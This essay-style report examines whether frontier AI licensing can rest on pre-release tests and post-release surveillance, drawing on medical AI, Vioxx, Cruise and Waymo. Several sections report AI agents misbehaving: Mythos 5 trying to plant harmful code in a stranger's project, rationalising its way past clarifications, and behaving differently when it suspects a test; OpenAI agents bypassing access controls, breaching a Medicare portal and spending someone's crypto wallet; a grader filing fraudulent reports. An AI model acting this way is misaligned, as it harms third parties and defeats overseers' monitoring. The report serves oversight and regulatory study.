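Refusing licences makes sense if frontier models have a real chance of causing irreversible harm, if delay would produce better evidence or safeguards, and if the refusal can be enforced against nearly everyone able to build such a model. If regulators demand a quantitative guarantee, someone must also be able to build an accurate, auditable world model for the situations that matter. Otherwise, the demand amounts to a permanent ban.

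Regulating large developers works only if dangerous capabilities remain expensive and the companies' practices greatly affect the risk. Resilience is enough only if defenders can repair weaknesses about as fast as attackers with AI can exploit them, in biology as well as in software. Sector rules work only if harm arises in uses that a regulator oversees. Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to a developer and the developer or its insurer can pay for it.

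If the cost of building a dangerous model falls to a few million dollars, refusing licences will be very hard to enforce, and a $1 billion spending threshold will miss most developers. Governments would then have to rely much more on resilience, even if defenders were not ready.

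## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

A regulator that licenses a product on the basis of tests assumes that people will use the same product that passed, in conditions like those of the tests. Medical AI is a good place to check this assumption, because researchers have measured the performance of some products again in the hospitals that use them.

### Two medical programs

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish breast-screening trial that tested software under almost the same conditions as those in which it would be used. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every X-ray, as usual. In the other, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each X-ray and helped them spot cancers. Screening detected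 80.5% of cancers in the group with the software and 73.8% in the other. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms.

Finding more cancers helps little if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those missed by screening and diagnosed before the next appointment or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The software passed because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below that limit. It is still unclear whether the software reduces interval cancers, because there were only about 82 with it and 93 without it.

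These results should hold for Swedish screening because the trial took place within it, with the same radiologists and the same kind of patients. They are a weaker guide to countries where one radiologist reads each X-ray. Almost five years also passed between the first participant's enrolment and the publication of the results in January 2026, and developers release and replace several generations of frontier models in that time.

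The sepsis model made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, had a fixed use but still performed worse in a hospital than the company's documents indicated. Hundreds of hospitals used the model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents indicated that it would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported a figure of 63% across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where guessing would give 50%.

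About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. In 1,000 stays it would therefore catch 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and raise about 158 false alarms.

Part of the explanation is that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and used doctors' antibiotic orders as one of the model's inputs. Such a model does well on patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, who least need an alert. A later Michigan study, published in 2024, counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act, and found the model about as good as guessing. Epic had revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. The FDA had never reviewed the original version. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis program from another company, Prenosis.

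FDA review does not guarantee a test in realistic conditions either. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 43% of them. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial like the Swedish one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This is only a correlation, and companies recall devices for many reasons, some of them trivial. But a trial in ordinary clinics could often have found the faults that appear within a year.

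### Three ways in which frontier models differ

The sepsis model failed even though everyone knew what it was for, and a frontier model has no fixed range of uses. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think that people use such models in too many settings to list accurately, but that a representative set might be possible.

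In most safety tests, testers choose difficult or hostile requests rather than a representative sample. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it gives little information about how often they will happen in use. Suppose a model fails 5% of hostile requests in a test. With that same result, it will fail about once in 2,000 requests in use if 1 request in 100 is hostile, and about once in 2 million if only 1 in 100,000 is.

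The second difference is that users can make a model more capable after the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A customer who allows more computing than the testers did may therefore have a more capable system with the same model. Fine-tuning, which is further training by anyone who has the model's weights, can also undo a safeguard. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, and found that the method worked but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

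A regulator can address some of this by requiring tests with the best tools and the largest computing budget that users could plausibly have. Such tests become less reliable the longer the model stays in use, since nobody knows what tools will exist in a year.

The third difference is that frontier models, unlike X-ray software, can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests, which consist mainly of invented examples.

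Test results can mislead in either direction when a model recognises that it is in a test. They overstate the danger if the model does things to people in an exercise that it would not do to real people, because it takes them to be fictional. A model may also behave unusually well because it suspects that its conduct is being tested, in which case the results understate the danger.

Better tests are possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment. But the set-up has to be checked again with each new model, because a more capable one may notice clues that its predecessor missed.

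### AISI's replay of a test that went wrong

In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

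The model had described the stranger as a character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An AI agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step of the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that stated or implied that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue from the edited summary. Another AI model simulated the internet, so the agent's actions could not reach anyone.

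The experiment had 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Mythos 5 kept attacking at every level, including in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. By the rule of three, its true rate of holding back when given 16 clarifications is probably no more than 12%.

In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The new description therefore changed the model's answers but not its conduct. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between answers and conduct nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the person was real.

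Mythos 5 would have passed a licensing test made up only of questions on this point. The FDA's idea of starting with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour has the same weakness if nobody then monitors the device in use.

Most of the model's reasons for thinking the target was fictional were bad. When asked whether the person was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers as evidence that the project was part of the exercise, although human programmers commonly keep such files. Some answers treated the clock showing 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that the model's reasoning became biased towards conclusions that let it finish, but they could not confirm this without access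 to the training data.

One further change did make a large difference. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25 instead of all 25, which is still far too many given that attacking was explicitly prohibited.

### Newer models

The researchers also wrote 100 new scenarios, each a simulated hacking exercise with outsiders whom the model was supposed to leave alone, and ran each several times. These are the shares of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

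| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Within months, such attempts had almost disappeared in Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 made none in 300 runs, which would put its true rate below 1%. But the later models also much more often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall reflects better behaviour and how much reflects better recognition of tests. The 1% limit holds for exercises that look like these, and would carry over to real work only if the model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect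 a test.

GPT-5.5 has the same score as Opus 5.5, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, or expected to. Its more capable successors scored 7% and then 32%. A regulator with a pass mark of zero would have treated GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 alike. It would have learned more from why each attempt stopped than from how many succeeded.

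GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate how often it would behave badly in use. In 89% of its runs the model stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which they were, and it may behave better when they are real. The researchers still advise against discounting bad conduct in such cases, because in July Mythos 5 was just as ready to call its target simulated when the target was a real person. They also cite an OpenAI figure for models doing real work inside the company, where 0.76% of the traffic contained signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

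### How far evidence can be stretched

All these results concern one situation, and a regulator has to decide about others. Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how well anyone can test them, which determines what evidence is available and what an assessor can check:

| The system | What the evidence rests on | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and testers can examine it directly | Measurements of the system itself | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
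| Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests over a limited range, experience with similar systems, and mature theories for extrapolating | Part of the answer |
| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components and established engineering | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| Is unlike anything before it | Analogy and contested theory | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led experts to agree |

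The Swedish software, when used as it was in the trial, is close to the first row. A car on city streets belongs in the second row, and a reactor that exists only as a design belongs in the third. The paper puts a future superintelligence in the fourth. A finished frontier model seems to belong in the second row. A model that a company has yet to train seems to belong in the third, or in the fourth if it is expected to do things that no earlier model could.

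The second row depends on a theory for extrapolating from test results, and hardly any exists for frontier models. An engineer who has loaded a steel beam with several weights can say roughly how it will behave under the next one. In AISI's replays, going from no clarifications to 16 made no difference to Mythos 5's conduct, but adding one more sentence stopped most of the attacks. Nobody could have predicted that from the first nine levels. For now, a regulator who puts a frontier model in the second row is relying on a confidence that has been justified only in mature fields.

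The paper is mainly about the people who decide, and it raises the concern that a company can now give them a polished safety case, perhaps written largely by AI, that none of them understands. It recommends that they state what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it, and that they ask questions such as how the case would change if the system were used more widely. It also recommends listing every simplification, with reasons for thinking it true enough for the decision. One such simplification is that the test resembles real use. Usually nobody writes this down, whereas carmakers have to compare their simulators with real cars.

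The method is still untested with actual decision-makers. The paper works through two cases, one of them about a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its code. In that case, the exercise changed the company's decision, and it chose to develop controls and gather evidence and leave deployment for later.

### Would a narrower licence restore the assumption?

Barrett and colleagues think that added controls and gradual deployment can move a system up the table. A licence could do this by restricting use. For example, it might allow a model only to answer letters for insurance companies, with a fixed set of tools, a fixed computing budget and no internet access. Testers could then give the model a sample of real letters and exactly the tools it will have, and learn something about how it would behave under the licence.

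This would address the first two differences fairly well. It would help less with the third, although testers with plenty of real letters can make a test that looks like real work. It would give up much of what makes a general-purpose model valuable, and it could not apply to open-weight models.

Limiting a system to a narrow use is not enough by itself to make tests before release predict its behaviour. Epic's model had one task in one kind of institution, and the developer's figures still did not hold in Michigan. Insurance letters in another country, or after a flood, might differ just as much from the sample. The licence holder would have to test again in each new setting, as Epic later advised hospitals to do.

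In the July incident, Mythos 5 also had a limited task, but the limit consisted mostly of words. A restriction on use restores the assumption only if the model cannot get around it. The licence would therefore have to specify barriers, such as a server without a route to the internet, and someone would have to test those too. Testing such barriers is ordinary security engineering, which people understand far better than they understand the model.

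### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict behaviour in use is to write down a prediction and compare it with what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, deleted the last reply and had the new model write its own. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. The researchers froze the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its use, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They made similar comparisons for earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

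The method predicted large changes much better than the standard tests OpenAI was using for its launch decisions. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right 92% of the time. The standard tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. They were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. In that case, the researchers expected GPT-5.4 to pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and it did so 35.2 times. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between their replay and the real service, and estimate that a perfect replay would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for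 GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. That is reasonable when the two models are much alike, but regulators most need forecasts when a new model is different.

A regulator could make this a condition of the licence. The developer would file its forecasts, with error margins, before release, and the regulator would compare them with measurements a few months later. The evidence would be convincing if, over a series of releases that included at least one large jump in capability, the real rates fell inside the margins about as often as the developer had claimed, and the forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming no change. The forecasts would have to cover agents with tools as well as chat. The model should also classify replayed conversations as tests about as often as it does real ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came close, classifying 5.1%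 of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

If a developer's forecasts kept failing, that would show that its tests are a poor basis for a licence, whatever its models scored. Even harmless failures would be useful evidence, because the developer uses the same methods to support its claims about more harmful behaviour.

Such a record cannot cover the rarest harms. OpenAI says its method works only for behaviour that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages. Sampling more conversations would lower that limit, but not enough to cover an event that has never occurred. The conversations also come from people using an older model, who had no reason to ask for what only the new one can do.

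## Whether harm can be seen in time and the product withdrawn

Forecasts miss the rarest harms, so a regulator that licenses frontier models has to expect to discover some harms only after release. Surveillance can make up for the missing evidence only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the product, reports it truthfully and stops it before it grows too large. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for more than four years after the first strong warning.

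### Vioxx: the four years between two trials

Vioxx, or rofecoxib, went on sale in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. Its maker, Merck, compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial called VIGOR, which had 8,076 patients (Mukherjee 2001). Vioxx did cause less stomach trouble, but 20 of the patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those on naproxen. Each group had about 2,700 patient-years of treatment, so the heart attack rate was five times as high on Vioxx (0.74 against 0.15 per 100 patient-years).

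The FDA received these results in June 2000. The article that doctors read in November left out three of the 20 heart attacks, which made the danger look confined to patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), reports that at least two of the article's authors knew about all three heart attacks four and a half months before it appeared.

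The article still showed a large difference, but its authors attributed it to naproxen, which they thought protected the heart. To explain a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of 14%. It also pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx cumulatively, in order of date. By the end of 2000 they included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with Vioxx was 2.3 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). It concluded from this that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was.

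In April 2002 the label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes. The result that ended sales came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevents bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 of the 1,287 patients who took Vioxx and 26 of the 1,299 who took a placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Because the comparison group took a placebo, a protective effect of the comparison drug could not explain the difference. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug, four years and three months after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

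Those who waited had some reason to. Bresalier and colleagues point out that other pooled trials had shown no significant difference between Vioxx and placebo, and that observational studies had conflicting results. The 2005 paper also found that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have made it hard for short trials to detect. But the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found no substantial change in the relative risk over time. A placebo trial started in 2000 to test for this risk might therefore have detected it sooner.

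The delay mattered because so many people were taking the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* puts the number of users at over 80 million and the excess in the APPROVe trial at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. At that rate, there would have been about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes worldwide. That figure is probably much too high, because the trial's patients took Vioxx for 2.4 years on average and many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks, but even a tenth of it would be about 130,000.

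### Why reports from doctors missed it

Vioxx increased the rate of clotting events, such as heart attacks, that were already common. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on the drug, with the same risks as the patients in the APPROVe trial. The doctor would expect 1.5 clotting events a year with Vioxx and 0.8 without it. More than half of such doctors would see one event or none in a year. Those who saw two or three would have little reason to blame a painkiller, since their patients were old enough to have heart attacks anyway.

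A drug's harm is much easier to notice when the illness it causes is otherwise rare. If a drug raised the yearly risk of some disease from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a million users would suffer about 100 cases a year instead of one, and doctors would soon ask what those patients had in common. At the rates in APPROVe, a million Vioxx users would suffer about 7,200 extra clotting events a year, but each one would look like an event that could have happened without the drug.

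Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what two kinds of surveillance could have detected. The World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects received its first report of an acute heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx at the end of 2003. The reports would have triggered a statistical alert in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. Doctors and patients reported these after reading the news, or perhaps after lawyers encouraged them to.

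Health records from four European countries, by contrast, showed a strong association in the third quarter of 2000. Hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects the drug.

The comparison makes the health records look slightly better than they should. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for differences between the patients who took Vioxx and those who didn't, and they note that access to such data can lag by six months to a year. They searched the WHO database for only three terms, which did not include plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed earlier reports there. They also knew in advance which drug and illness to look for.

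Better detection might not have been enough either, because VIGOR had already found the danger and people explained it away. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, a study of 1.39 million patients led by the FDA's David Graham found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attacks. Senator Charles Grassley accused FDA officials of having silenced Graham a few weeks before the withdrawal.

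### Late warnings and unfinished studies

Regulators quite often learn something serious about a drug after approving it, though Vioxx was unusual in its scale. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA later added its most serious kind of warning or issued a safety communication, or the product was withdrawn for safety reasons. Only three were withdrawn. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* puts withdrawals higher, at about 4% of new drugs, but its estimate covers different drugs and a different period.

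These numbers are partly reassuring, since a warning means surveillance found a problem and the regulator acted. But the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. At that speed, most warnings about AI models would come when few people still used them.

Regulators also depend on studies that companies promise to carry out after approval. Moore and Furberg found in 2014 that, five years after approval, companies had fulfilled 31% of the commitments attached to drugs approved in 2008. Woloshin and colleagues found in 2017 that, five or six years after the FDA asked for studies in 2009 and 2010, companies had completed a little over half of them and had not started about a fifth.

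Some of these studies had later deadlines, and patients are hard to recruit for a trial of a drug they can already get from a pharmacy. But a company that is selling its product also gains little from finishing a study that might hurt sales. An AI developer would have the same incentive not to finish, and could also let a study lapse because a newer model had replaced the one being studied. A licence would have to make the developer responsible for finishing its studies, so that an unfinished study of one model counted against the application for the next.

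### The Cruise collision

Regulators can suspend a product quickly when its harm is visible. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

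On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars in other states, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The cars' recordings showed what had gone wrong, so engineers could correct the same fault in every car.

The weakest part of the process was getting truthful reports from the company. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown everything. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging, although many people at the company knew of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million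 penalty, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

Without the dragging, the crash looks like another driver's fault. A human driver could hardly have avoided hitting somebody thrown in front of the car, and an official who knew only that much would have had little reason to suspend Cruise. The evidence of a design fault was in the dragging, which Cruise didn't describe. Officials learned of it because the crash happened on a public street and a second agency had the video. An incident on an AI developer's own computers may have no outside witness.

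### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI set up a public page listing unauthorised actions by its agents after one of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

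In one case, a model that OpenAI was testing internally tried to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked its request, the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. In another, on 26 June, a model came across somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something it needed for its task, which OpenAI found out in September.

Once OpenAI looked, tracing what had happened was easy, and far easier than it is for a drug. The logs recorded each action, and in both cases the model had written down doubts about whether it should go ahead. The hard part was noticing a few bad runs among an enormous number of ordinary ones. Developers leave much of this monitoring to other AI models, which can also fail. The automated grader that scored the hospital task did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. On 6 October another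 grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

OpenAI disclosed that last case within ten days, and it now monitors all its evaluation traffic and all its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The summer's delays may therefore be a poor predictor of future ones. The total of 19 is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out whatever the monitors missed.

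### The Medicare portal

One incident from June has an unusually complete record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

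| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
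| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |

A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Under California's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents, counted from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have arrived two weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI's staff recorded anything. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs, and Services Australia began to investigate only after reading the email.

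The email went to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and it stayed there for almost 36 hours. Governments could easily fix this by giving developers a contact who answers at night and requiring them to use it.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records or kept its access. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. The harm seems to have been small, but an agent that had set out to do damage would have had twelve weeks before the system's owner heard about it.

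### Which models can be switched off

Carpenter and Ezell observe that the FDA's power to remove a drug from sale makes approval reversible in practice. A recalled drug disappears fairly quickly because pharmacies return their stock and patients finish the tablets they have at home.

A hosted model is even easier to withdraw. The developer can close one account, tighten a safeguard for all users, restore an earlier version or shut the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

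Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. Malicious code it wrote keeps running, and whoever holds stolen data still has it. Withdrawal also gets harder as more people depend on the model. If hospitals and power companies use it every hour, an official with ambiguous evidence of harm will hesitate to withdraw it, much as regulators did with Vioxx. A licence could make withdrawal less disruptive by requiring the developer to keep an older version ready to take over and to rehearse the switch.

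None of this works for an open-weight model, which people run on their own machines. The developer doesn't see their requests, so it can't notice misuse, and it can't make anyone install a corrected version. A court could order websites to take the weights down, but every existing copy would still work, and copies don't get used up the way a drug's tablets do.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The largest models need expensive computers, so a government might keep some people from running them at scale. Such limits would slow the use of a dangerous model but not recall it, and they would matter less as hardware became cheaper.

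A stolen model is worse than an open-weight model in one respect, because the developer may not know that it has been stolen. The public knows that an open-weight model exists and can prepare for it.

Published weights can't be withdrawn, so surveillance could inform the decision to release them only if a period of hosted use came first. The record from that period would be incomplete, though, because it would only show how people used the model with its safeguards in place and the developer watching, and both of those end when the weights are published.

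### Delay against spread

How much a delay costs depends on how the harm grows. Take a drug with a million users that causes 7.2 extra clotting events per 1,000 users a year, the excess in APPROVe. If it takes t years to detect the harm and withdraw the drug, the number of extra events is

7,200 × t

Each month that a regulator delays allows about 600 more events, so a four-year delay allows 28,800 and a two-year delay allows 14,400. The harm is proportional to the delay, so any improvement in surveillance that lets the regulator act sooner reduces it.

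Now suppose that somebody uses an AI model to write a program that breaks into computers and copies itself, and that the number of infected machines doubles every hour. Starting from one, the number after t hours is

2^t

If a self-copying program starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every hour, it reaches about 1,000 after 10 hours and about a million after 20. Stopping the program after 10 hours instead of 20 prevents 99.9% of those infections, and each hour of delay doubles the total. In the 36 hours that OpenAI's email sat in the Australian inbox, such a program would have run out of computers to infect. The Slammer worm of 2003, written without AI, spread much faster than this. It doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

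Withdrawing the model would not stop this program either, because the program no longer needs the model. The only effective protections are to stop the model from writing it or to give the other computers defences that work without waiting for a person.

Most failures of a hosted model accumulate as the drug's harm does, but faster. If a model handles 100 million tasks a day and fails seriously in 1 out of 10 million, it causes 10 serious failures a day. Over 83 days, the time it took OpenAI to tell Services Australia, there would be 830. If the developer noticed and corrected the fault in two days, there would be 20. Better monitoring could therefore prevent most of these failures, and the developer has the logs needed to do it.

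### Where surveillance would be enough

Surveillance can manage harms from a hosted model that are individually limited, frequent enough to appear in the logs, and recognisable to a reviewer. Dangerous medical advice, faulty code and agents that exceed their permissions mostly meet these conditions. A regulator could reasonably license such a model on incomplete evidence if the developer kept usable logs, searched them continuously and had shown that it could withdraw the model within hours.

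A small rise in a common problem is harder to detect, for the same reason that Vioxx's harm was. If long conversations with a chatbot made depression slightly more common among its users, no doctor would notice, and the developer's logs would not record who became ill. Detecting the rise would require a comparison, such as giving a new version to a random half of consenting users and following the health of both groups. Because this harm develops slowly, even a late result would come in time to prevent much of it.

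Surveillance after release does little against harm that spreads by itself, a first incident that is already a catastrophe, or a model that hides its behavior from the people and programs monitoring it. If a model is open-weight or stolen, surveillance may reveal the harm, but no one can withdraw the model. If any of these dangers is realistic, a promise to watch closely after release cannot replace evidence the regulator should have had beforehand.

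## What the remaining risk should be compared with

A regulator that accepts some remaining risk has to decide how much is too much. It needs a comparator, meaning an existing practice, product or level of performance against which to judge the new product's risk. A drug reviewer compares patients' outcomes with those expected on a placebo or an existing treatment. A device reviewer usually compares the product with a predicate device, and vehicle authorities use a competent and careful human driver. The FAA sets a fixed limit for aircraft.

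Whether a regulator approves a product can depend on what it compares the risk with. Suppose a new drug cures an illness that kills 1 patient in 10, but the drug itself kills 1 in 1,000. Taking it is far safer than going untreated. But if an older drug cures as many patients and kills only 1 in 10,000, the new one is ten times as dangerous. Under a fixed limit of 1 death in a million, both drugs would fail and patients would die of the illness.

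### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driving offers the best case for a human comparator, because robotaxis and people do the same job on the same streets, and both can be judged by crashes per mile. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. These are the results that Waymo (2026) announced in September:

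| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are rough estimates based on those counts, assuming the human figures are exact.

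The crash rates for human drivers are estimates too. Waymo starts with police crash records and total mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both vehicles' miles. Counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

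Waymo also raises the injury figure for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries, but it counts only its own cases that a police report confirms, and it can't always get the report in time, so it may miss some. Even if Waymo's true number were 10 instead of 3, the reduction would still be 83%.

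An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found much the same. IIHS read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and picked out those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more such crashes per mile than human drivers, though on little mileage. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

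### What the crash data leave open

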